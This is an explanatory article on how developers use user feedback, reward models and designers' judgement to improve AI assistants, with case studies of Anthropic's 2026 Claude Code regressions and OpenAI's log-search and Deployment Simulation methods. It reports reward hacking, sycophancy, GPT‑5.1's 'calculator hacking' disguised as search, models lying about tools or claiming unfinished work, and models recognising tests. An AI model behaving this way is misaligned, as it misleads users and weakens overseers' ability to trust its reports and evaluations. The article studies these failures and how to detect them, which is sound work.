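# Aggregated User Feedback and Designers' Judgement in Improving AI Assistants

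## How user signals and designers' judgement shape an assistant

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Meta AI, answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. It runs on a large language model, which is first trained to predict text using an enormous collection of writing, then trained further to behave as an assistant. Developers often repeat this further training. GPT‑4o, for some time the main model in ChatGPT, had five major updates in about a year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

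Developers use both user signals and their own judgement to decide what an update should change. A user signal is any recorded behaviour that the developer takes as evidence of how good a response was. Some signals are explicit feedback, which users give on purpose, for instance by clicking a thumbs-down or choosing between two answers. The rest are implicit feedback, which the developer infers from actions such as rephrasing a question, keeping an edit or coming back the next day. Designers' judgement is what the people who build the assistant decide users need, based on principles, expertise and time spent trying it out.

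Designers need both user feedback and their own judgement to improve an assistant. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in spring 2025, and no team can anticipate everything that so many people will ask. But a thumbs-down records only that a user disliked a response, so designers have to judge why.

### From example answers to weighted scores

The further training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer shows the model a broad set of good answers written by people or existing models, and the model learns to produce similar ones. Next comes reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines scores from several sources, which are meant to capture whether an answer is correct, helpful and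 safe, whether it follows the company's guidelines, and whether users like it.

People cannot score every response during training, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rating a person would give. The predicted rating then serves as the score. Lambert stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model is a proxy, since developers cannot write down what people want as a formula and instead train on an estimate of it.

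The weights on the scores matter as much as the scores do. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, put a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart. Take two equally safe answers with invented scores. One gets 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for predicted hearts, the other 0.6 and 0.9. Leaving out safety, which adds the same to both, a weight of 0.1 on hearts puts the more helpful answer ahead, by 0.59 to 0.51. A weight of 0.3 puts it behind, by 0.65 to 0.69. (Han and colleagues applied their three scores to separate sets of prompts instead of adding them up for each answer, but the weights governed the same trade-off.)

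Because the score stands in for something harder to measure, training can raise it in unintended ways without producing the improvement the designers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a model that Meta trained to earn hearts began ending messages with affectionate goodbyes. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It is a particular danger when the score depends on approval, since many people like to hear that they are right. Lambert adds that developers often do not think to include sycophancy in the criteria they give the people who rate answers.

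### Where each source of judgement enters

Designers apply their judgement before any user has seen the new model. OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that sets out how its models should behave, then trains the models towards it and tests them against it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and the writers usually aim to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), generally favours cultivating good judgement in the model over giving it strict rules, and it explains the rules it keeps.

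Designers also write the guidelines that paid annotators follow when rating responses. Lambert reports that these guidelines are intricate, full of corner cases and priorities, and that even a smaller contract for such ratings can cost about $500,000. Han and colleagues object that annotators' ratings reflect preferences that researchers defined, which may differ from those of everyday users. That seems right, but picking a user signal to train on is also a designer's decision, and by their own account it often begins with "vibes", which they check later by examining the resulting models.

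Developers use data on users' behaviour in three ways. First, it helps them find faults, because a cluster of thumbs-downs or a search through usage logs (stored records of users' conversations and actions) can reveal a failure that nobody thought to test for. Second, they can train a reward model on users' ratings. Third, it helps them decide whether to launch a new version, mainly through A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to two versions of the product and compare a metric. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

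Besides the A/B test, developers run offline evaluations, which test the model on a fixed set of prompts without live users. Experienced model designers also spend a good deal of time talking with the new version to judge whether it feels helpful and respectful, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". When the results of these checks conflict, someone has to decide which to follow. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update of ChatGPT on the basis of good test results, even though some testers were uneasy about it.

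### What each signal records

Asking for thumbs or votes interrupts people, which is one reason researchers are interested in signals that users already produce. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback, such as requests for clarification, in two existing collections of chat logs. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) goes further and trains models on mouse movements, with eye tracking as a second source.

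| Signal | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether a user who chose to click liked the response | The reason, and the view of everyone who did not click |
| Heart reaction | A moment of warmth or delight | Dislike, and whether the answer was right |
| Choice between two answers | Which answer the user preferred side by side | Whether either was good enough |
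| Correction or rephrased question | That something went wrong, and sometimes how to fix it | Faults the user did not notice |
| Keeping or undoing an edit | Whether the user found the work usable at the time | Errors that surface later |
| Retention: the share of users who return within a set period | Whether people came back | Which response brought them back, and whether it did them good |
| Mouse movement or gaze | Which text the user pointed at or looked at | Whether attention meant approval or confusion |

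Richer signals can also mislead developers, because a correction may apply only to the user who made it. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should have been vegan. The complaint is clear and easy to act on, but a developer who trained on it would push vegan recipes on everyone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a language model classified only 47.9% of real corrections as relevant to all users who might ask the same question.

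### Turning choices into scores

A choice between two answers yields a winner and no number, while reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assigns each item a score *r* and gives the probability that a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* as

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. If users prefer answer A to answer B in 75 comparisons out of 100, the formula puts A's score above B's by ln 3, or about 1.10. To train a reward model, a developer adjusts it until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The reward model takes the prompt and the response as input, so it can also score responses that no one has compared.

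LMArena applies the formula to whole models. This public website began as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena and was renamed Arena in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes, after which the site shows the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built the site, explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparisons over marks out of ten because they could not hold so many different people to one grading standard. Arena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, uses the votes to estimate one score for each model. Companies also use the site before launching a model, and Arena's *FAQ* explains that unreleased models appear there under codenames.

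Leaderboards of this kind usually scale the scores so that a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds of winning. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, use that convention for Compar:IA, a similar site that the French government runs. On their scale, the 75-to-25 preference above is a gap of about 191 points.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. A set of choices can therefore rank answers without showing whether any of them is acceptable. Visitors to Chatbot Arena can report that neither answer is acceptable by pressing a "both are bad" button. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In the fourteen pairs that met often in both years,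 the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Over 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. The rise in "both are bad" votes persisted when they compared each voter's earlier and later votes and when they controlled for the kind of prompt, so the most likely explanation is that people's standards rose. A developer who watched only absolute ratings could have mistaken those higher standards for a decline in the product.

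The formula also gives each item a single score for all users. A 75% preference for A produces a score difference of 1.10 whether most users lean slightly towards A, or three quarters firmly want A and the rest just as firmly want B.

### Why a signal can mislead

Most users never rate anything. In Han and colleagues' data, about one message in a thousand received a heart. This low rate is a problem because the people who respond are not a random sample. Whether someone clicks depends on how they feel, what they were doing and the style of the answer.

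Counting thumbs-up clicks can favour the version of an assistant that satisfies fewer users. In a hypothetical example, a developer compares two versions by counting the clicks on a million responses from each, with every response sent to a different user. Version A satisfies 90% of users, and 0.1% of those satisfied users click, which makes 900 clicks. Version B satisfies 80%, but 0.15% of its satisfied users click, which makes 1,200. They may click more often because B is chattier and ends its responses warmly. By this measure B appears a third better, although it leaves 100,000 more users dissatisfied.

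A bigger test would not help, because the gap of 300 clicks is already much larger than the 46 or so by which chance typically shifts the difference between counts of this size. B would win the A/B test with great confidence. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, but it does not affect who in each group decides to click. The developer also cannot infer the satisfaction rate from the clicks, since 1,200 clicks could equally come from a version that satisfies 96% of users, if 0.125% of those satisfied users click.

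Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, measured the same ambiguity with simulated ratings, where they knew the true quality. They assumed that unhappy users respond more readily than happy ones, and varied how much more. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only with rough outside figures for how often users respond. Without those figures, comparable corrections were still off by 22 to 33 points. They also cite a live system where ratings implied 34% quality against a corrected estimate of 83%, but this example deserves less weight than the simulation because it comes from their own earlier filing.

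Users also rate a response moments after reading it, before they have sent the letter it drafted, taken its advice or used its code for a month. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

People often ask a question because they do not know the answer, so they may be unable to check the one they get. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a study of model leaderboards, argues that preference votes favour perceived helpfulness and constrain factual correctness only weakly. *compar:IA* (2026) raises the possibility that some voters on the French site do not read both answers carefully and go by length, tone or formatting. The votes there are consistent with this. Across 137,113 of them, Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, after they accounted for which model wrote the answer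 and for other formatting. The figure fell to 11% when they also accounted for length and language.

Some of that may not be bias. Bold text can make an answer easier to use, and a longer answer may be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues removed the style effects from the ranking, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking tracked ability any better. Chiang and colleagues found that ordinary visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. The worry is strongest where an error takes special knowledge to spot or shows up only later.

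### Preference, benefit and intention

A developer who asks whether an update made the assistant better may be asking whether users prefer the new responses now, whether the responses benefit them later, or whether the assistant behaves as its designers intend. For example, a student who asks for the solution to a homework problem may well prefer a complete worked answer. Hints might teach the student more, but only a later test could show that. The designers may have decided that the assistant should coach, or that an adult who asks for an answer should get it.

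Both companies recognise the gap in their guidelines. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, the final goals behind them and the user's long-term wellbeing. They also ask it to respect the user's right to make their own decisions, which can conflict with these aims. OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for user benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit users.

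Thumbs ratings and votes are evidence of what users prefer now. Measuring longer-term benefit requires a later check, such as an exam result or the number of faults in the code after a month. Retention is ambiguous evidence of benefit, because people return both to things that help them and to things that are merely hard to stop using. To check whether a model behaves as its designers intended, a developer can compare its responses with the written guidelines, as OpenAI does with a set of test scenarios drawn from the Model Spec. A model could pass every test and still serve its users badly if the people who wrote the guidelines had misjudged what users need.

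## Claude Code in 2026: user complaints that internal tests did not reproduce

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers. A user describes a task, and the Claude model reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands, sometimes in a session that lasts for days. From early March 2026, users complained that the tool had become worse and that it ignored instructions, stopped too early and took shortcuts. At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the problems in its tests or its staff's own use. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes the company had made to the product around the model. The API, through which other companies' software uses Claude, was unaffected.

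### Three changes in seven weeks

Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and an "effort" setting controls how much it reasons. More reasoning generally improves the result, but it takes longer and uses more tokens, the fragments of text Anthropic counts to measure each subscriber's usage. When Anthropic released the model Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users then reported that Claude reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and on 7 April the company reversed the decision.

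On 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce the processing needed to resume an old Claude Code session. Claude Code sends the whole conversation with every message, and a temporary store called a cache lets the servers avoid reprocessing the earlier part. The cache expires after an hour without activity, so the servers must process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, explained on the forum Hacker News to 6keZbCECT2uB, a user who often leaves sessions idle for days, that someone returning to a conversation of 900,000 tokens could use a significant part of their usage limit on one message. Cherny's team had tried giving advice on social media and adding a tip inside the product. It then experimented with removing old material from the conversation, and removing old reasoning worked best.

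To save tokens, the team meant to remove the reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, Claude Code removed it again on every later turn, so Claude kept editing files without any record of why it had made its earlier edits. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The repeated deletions also caused cache misses that wasted tokens, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

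The last change concerned Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to write at length. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude Code sends the model. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls (such as opening a file or running a test) and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm, and Anthropic released the line with the model on 16 April. Wider tests then linked it to worse coding, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

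### Why the complaints were hard to read

| Dates in 2026 | Which of the three problems users could meet |
|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium effort by default |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium effort by default, and lost reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| 7–9 April | Lost reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| 10–15 April | None |
| 16–19 April | The limit on length |

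On the same day in late March, a Claude Code user who had accepted the default effort level and came back to a task after a long lunch could have met both problems, while one who had chosen high effort and finished each task in one sitting met neither. According to Anthropic, the overall effect looked like broad, inconsistent decline, which staff at first struggled to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

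Such complaints are also common. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that users accused OpenAI of making GPT‑4 "dumber" in 2023, and OpenAI denied making significant changes. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions a theory that people had grown used to Claude and now noticed its flaws. The theory was worth considering, since the standards of voters on Chatbot Arena had probably risen in the same way.

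Users disagreed about whether there had been a decline. In *Issue*, a Hacker News thread from 6 April, several people who split their work into small, well-specified steps had seen none, and one linked to an independent tracker that showed no problem. Another user had noticed the same deterioration while using Opus 4.6 through Copilot, a different company's product, which none of Anthropic's three changes would explain. Some of the complaints probably had other causes, or resulted only from bad luck and higher expectations.

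### Why internal tests missed the faults

The bug that deleted reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of software tests and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. Many employees were using a version of Claude Code built for trying new features, not the one customers had. An experiment that ran only inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

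Leaving a session idle for over an hour is ordinary use for some customers, though Anthropic describes it as a "corner case". Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated spending more time in old sessions than in new ones. One programmer's habits do not show how common this is. But Anthropic made the change because idle sessions were using up so many of users' tokens, so it had good reason to test what happened several turns after someone resumed one.

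Anthropic's internal tests of the length limit were too narrow. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The complaints that started the investigation dated from March, and the length limit was added in mid-April, so the complaints led Anthropic to a fault that they could not have been about.

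A drop of 3% is easy to miss because test scores vary from run to run. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at a standard set of programming tasks. Scores based on a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points. Scores also vary with computing resources. In Anthropic's experiments for *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, they differed by 6 points between the best- and worst-resourced test setups.

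Suppose the 3% drop was three percentage points and each run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so identical versions would differ by three or more points about 16% of the time. With ten runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to about 0.7 points, and a three-point drop would be easy to detect.

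Anthropic does not say how many runs it did or how many evaluations it tried before one showed a drop. If it tried many, one score could have dropped by chance. But both models did worse on the same evaluation, which makes chance less likely, and removing one line was an easy precaution.

### When users' complaints conflict

Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, along with much shorter waits on most tasks. Its designers judged the shorter waits worth the loss in intelligence, and Cherny described the setting as a "sweet spot" for most users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is therefore wrong to include the effort setting when it attributes all three problems to a failure of internal testing.

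They also believed that they were doing what users had asked. According to VentureBeat, Cherny told critics that the lower default was a response to feedback that Claude used too many tokens, while Anthropic later put more weight on the long waits. Many users suspected that the company was short of computing power. Anthropic denied degrading its models to cope with demand, but acknowledged in a statement to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, that growth had "stretched" its infrastructure. Outsiders cannot determine the motive, but less reasoning saves the company's computing power as well as the user's tokens. Designers should be especially careful with complaints when acting on them would also cut the designers' own costs.

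Each effort setting draws complaints from the users it hurts. Anthropic heard from users who were tired of waiting or running out of tokens when effort was high, and from users who were getting worse code when it was medium. In both periods, satisfied users had little reason to write in.

Adding up the complaints would not have shown which default was better. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users do simple work and 200 do hard work. High effort draws 40 complaints about delay, and medium effort draws 60 about quality. If medium effort saves each of the 800 ten minutes a week but adds half an hour of work for each of the 200, it saves 133 hours and adds 100. The number of complaints could be the same if it added a full hour for each of the 200, but medium effort would then add 200 hours and clearly be the worse default.

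Users' behaviour was also hard to interpret. Anthropic added notices at startup and made the effort selector more visible, yet most people stayed on medium. They may have been satisfied with it, ignored the notices, or not connected poor results with a setting they had never changed.

The users who objected offered an argument that does not depend on numbers. They preferred to start with high effort and choose a lower setting for simple tasks. Users can see a delay and know what to change, but they may not realize that more reasoning would have improved weak code. It therefore makes sense for the default to guard against the mistake users are less able to notice, although the drawback is that people who never open the settings get reasoning they may not need.

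A developer can also set different defaults for different groups of users. On 6 April, Cherny proposed testing high effort as the default for business subscribers. VentureBeat reports that, according to the product's public changelog, Anthropic restored that default the next day for those subscribers and for customers who connect through the API or a cloud provider. By the time of the April report, every user had a default of high or above.

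### From complaint to cause

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD. On 2 April, Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. It showed that Claude had shifted from reading files before changing them towards editing them straight away. This detail was much more useful to an investigator than a remark that Claude felt worse.

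The explanation was less well supported. Laurenzo's analysis estimated that reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny replied that an interface change that month had hidden reasoning from users, and that the lack of reasoning in their stored logs had probably affected the analysis. In *Issue*, a commenter who claimed to have written the analysis blamed a secret limit on subscribers that varied with demand. Anthropic denied this.

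Anthropic's early diagnosis was also incomplete. In a reply on 6 April, Cherny discussed the hidden reasoning, the effort default and "adaptive thinking", a February feature that lets the model vary how much it reasons. He did not mention the bug that had been deleting reasoning for eleven days.

Hours later, Cherny read five sessions that a user had submitted. All five used high effort, so the default effort setting could not explain the problem. Claude had invented facts on turns where it had done no reasoning, so Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested switching it off. One user reported a huge improvement, but another still got poor results. Anthropic's April report does not list adaptive thinking among the causes.

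Some of the public evidence was bad. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. Paul Calcraft, an independent researcher, pointed out that the earlier run had six tasks and the later one had 30. On the six tasks common to both runs, the score had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%. By Anthropic's dates, none of the three problems was active on 12 April.

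User complaints revealed problems in Claude Code that Anthropic's own tests had missed. The complaints alone could not identify the cause, because users see the result but not the settings, code and server changes behind it. A complaint is far more useful when engineers can examine the session or reproduce the failure. Anthropic credited its fixes to people who had reported problems through the product's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples.

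Occasionally a user finds the cause first. OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding tool, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported several smaller issues but no large one that explained a steady decline. In January 2026 a developer, johnzfitch, traced another fault to a security step that had shipped the previous October, and described it in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. By the developer's own account, the report to OpenAI included the cause, a way to reproduce the fault and measurements. Few of the people who click a thumbs-down have the skill to do this kind of debugging.

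### An earlier warning and the changes that followed

Anthropic had dealt with a similar problem seven months earlier. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributed a decline in response quality in August and early September to three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's models. One fault sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

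In the earlier incident, too, the faults overlapped and the evaluations missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. However, some symptoms were easier to trace than those of 2026. Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer suggest a fault in how the system picks its next word, whereas a complaint that Claude seems "less intelligent" could have almost any cause.

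After those faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality checks on the systems that serve customers. Checks on the model's servers would not necessarily catch the faults of 2026, which arose in Claude Code itself. The measures it announced in April 2026 are closer to the product:

- More employees will use exactly the version of Claude Code that the public has.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with further tests of what individual lines do.
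- The company's automated code reviewer will see more of the surrounding code. When Anthropic tried this on the March bug, Opus 4.7 found it and Opus 4.6 did not.
- Changes that might reduce intelligence will have a trial period, wider evaluations and a gradual release.

Gradual release may help most with working out which change caused a complaint. If 5% of users receive a change first, Anthropic can compare their complaints with everyone else's during the same week, instead of guessing which of several recent changes upset people. It would have helped less with the effort default, because a trial would probably have shown fewer complaints about waiting and more about quality, and the designers would still have had to decide which mattered more.

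## OpenAI's searches of ChatGPT conversation logs for failures

Anthropic learned of the faults in Claude Code from user complaints. Most people who get a poor answer never report it, but the conversation usually remains in the usage logs. OpenAI has published two ways of using ChatGPT's logs to find failures. One searches past conversations for signs that an answer upset the user. The other has an unreleased model answer old messages, so that OpenAI can count the model's failures before releasing it.

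No team could read so many conversations, so both methods use language models to read them. Anthropic had already done this with Clio, a system for summarizing how people use Claude. A language model briefly describes each conversation, software groups similar descriptions, and a second model titles and summarizes each group (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Analysts see only the summaries. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad topic.

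Clio can find patterns that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's staff used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which they would not have spotted from any single conversation. But grouping conversations by topic does not show which answers were bad.

### Conversations in which the user's mood worsens

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find failures without giving LLM judges, which are language models that assess responses, a list of what to look for. A judge reads a past conversation and looks for a point where the user's sentiment worsens, whether shown by an open complaint or a slight change of tone. It then considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might have caused the change, and quotes its evidence. Language models then cluster the diagnoses to find common themes.

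One user had felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources, named a different earthquake, and stood by its answer when the user objected. Another user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but didn't make clear whether it should delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT chose whole rows without asking, and the user reported losing all their data. A third waited for hours because ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it could not do.

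Sheahan reports that the judges also found faults that users seemed not to notice. In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT to polish a message asking someone for a gift card, a common request in romance scams. ChatGPT complied, though it had earlier advised against asking for money. The user did not complain. The judge examined the conversation only because the message itself was full of distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". The search would probably have missed a scam message written in a cheerful tone.

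Conversations in which sentiment worsened were roughly twice as likely to violate OpenAI's Model Spec. Sheahan says the judges work across millions of conversations but does not give the sample for this comparison or the share of conversations that contain a violation.

Those missing figures matter because such a search could miss most violations. Suppose sentiment worsens in 100,000 of a million conversations, and 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the others. Examining the 100,000 would find 2,000 violations but miss 9,000 in the rest. The search would be an efficient place to start, but it could not show how often ChatGPT fails.

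Sheahan found that the judges' diagnoses reproduced known differences between models, such as GPT‑5 having a cooler tone and making fewer untrue statements than GPT‑4o. This is good evidence that the judges detect real faults, but weaker evidence that they find unknown ones. Sheahan also compared the judges with human experts on conversations with more problems than usual. As a judge, GPT‑5 was better than the older models o3 and o1 at finding real faults without raising false alarms, and its severity scores were closer to the experts'.

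OpenAI uses sentiment to choose which conversations to examine, not to train its models. Sheahan does not state why, but the gift-card case suggests a reason. Refusing would have been better but might well have upset the user more. A model trained to keep users happy would learn to comply, which is a form of sycophancy. In a search, a misleading drop in sentiment does little harm, because the judge still has to decide whether ChatGPT did anything wrong. Training on sentiment could also make it less useful for finding failures, since a model might learn to soothe users without fixing the faults that upset them.

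### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The sentiment search can find a failure only after it has reached users. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a method for looking earlier, which it calls Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the steps:

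1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest, including the old answer.
2. Have the candidate model, which OpenAI is considering for release, write a new answer.
3. Run an automated audit of the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet described.
4. Have an LLM judge count each known kind of misbehaviour. Its rate in the simulation is the forecast.
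5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT‑5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT‑5, GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven covered harmful content, such as harassment, help with violent crime, or encouragement of emotional dependence on the assistant. The other nine mostly covered dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing web search results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

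One of the nine was a GPT‑5.1 behavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking. A user who received the right answer would have had no reason to be annoyed, so a search of the logs based on user sentiment could easily miss the behavior.

Williams and colleagues later simulated the release of GPT‑5.1 using conversations from GPT‑5, and concluded that their audit would have caught the habit before launch. The habit was fairly common, and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in that period. They accept that catching it would be limited evidence that the audit would catch others.

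Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested and behave better as a result. The researchers asked GPT‑5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of the examples in each group of conventional tests.

This advantage may not hold for agents, which carry out tasks using files, websites and other tools. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools' responses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several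 models.

The judge flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. The gap remained when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness of being tested. This makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it recognised the test, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

### How accurate the forecasts were

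OpenAI's usual check before a release uses challenging prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared this method with Deployment Simulation on predicting whether each of nine kinds of prohibited content would become more or less common. In 13 cases across three releases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). For GPT‑5.4 alone, Deployment Simulation was right in all four cases and the challenging prompts were right in two.

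Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremism. The extremism prompts drew no violations from any version, so they could not show a change. Without extremism, Deployment Simulation scores nine out of ten and the challenging prompts score seven. When small changes count as well, the scores are 20 and 16 out of 27. Deployment Simulation still scores higher, but by less than the percentages suggest.

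Results on difficult prompts can be misleading because a model may do worse on them while improving in ordinary use. Between GPT‑5 and GPT‑5.1, the share of unsafe answers to the difficult prompts on violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in real conversations their rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

Designers also need to know how common a failure will be. OpenAI's researchers calculated an error factor for each forecast by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. OpenAI reports a median error factor of 1.5. For a failure that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses, that would mean a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

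The table gives some of the results for GPT‑5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses. The last column shows the error from assuming that GPT‑5.4 would behave exactly like GPT‑5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT‑5.2, actual | GPT‑5.4, forecast | GPT‑5.4, actual | Error factor of forecast | Error factor if no change assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
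| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but it also forecast a steep fall in calculator hacking, which instead tripled. Over all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change, by the statistical measure the researchers had chosen in advance. They were closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

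OpenAI emphasizes the categories that changed most because they matter most in deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows which categories those are until after the release. A designer who sees a forecast of a sharp change cannot tell whether it is like the forecast for lying about tools or the one for calculator hacking.

Most of the large errors came from the simulation's technical setup. The researchers showed this by having GPT‑5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations again. Because the model and the messages were the same, any systematic difference in the rates had to come from the setup. They estimate that a perfectly faithful setup would have reduced the largest error factor from 21 to about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that differed from ChatGPT's own, and say they have since fixed it.

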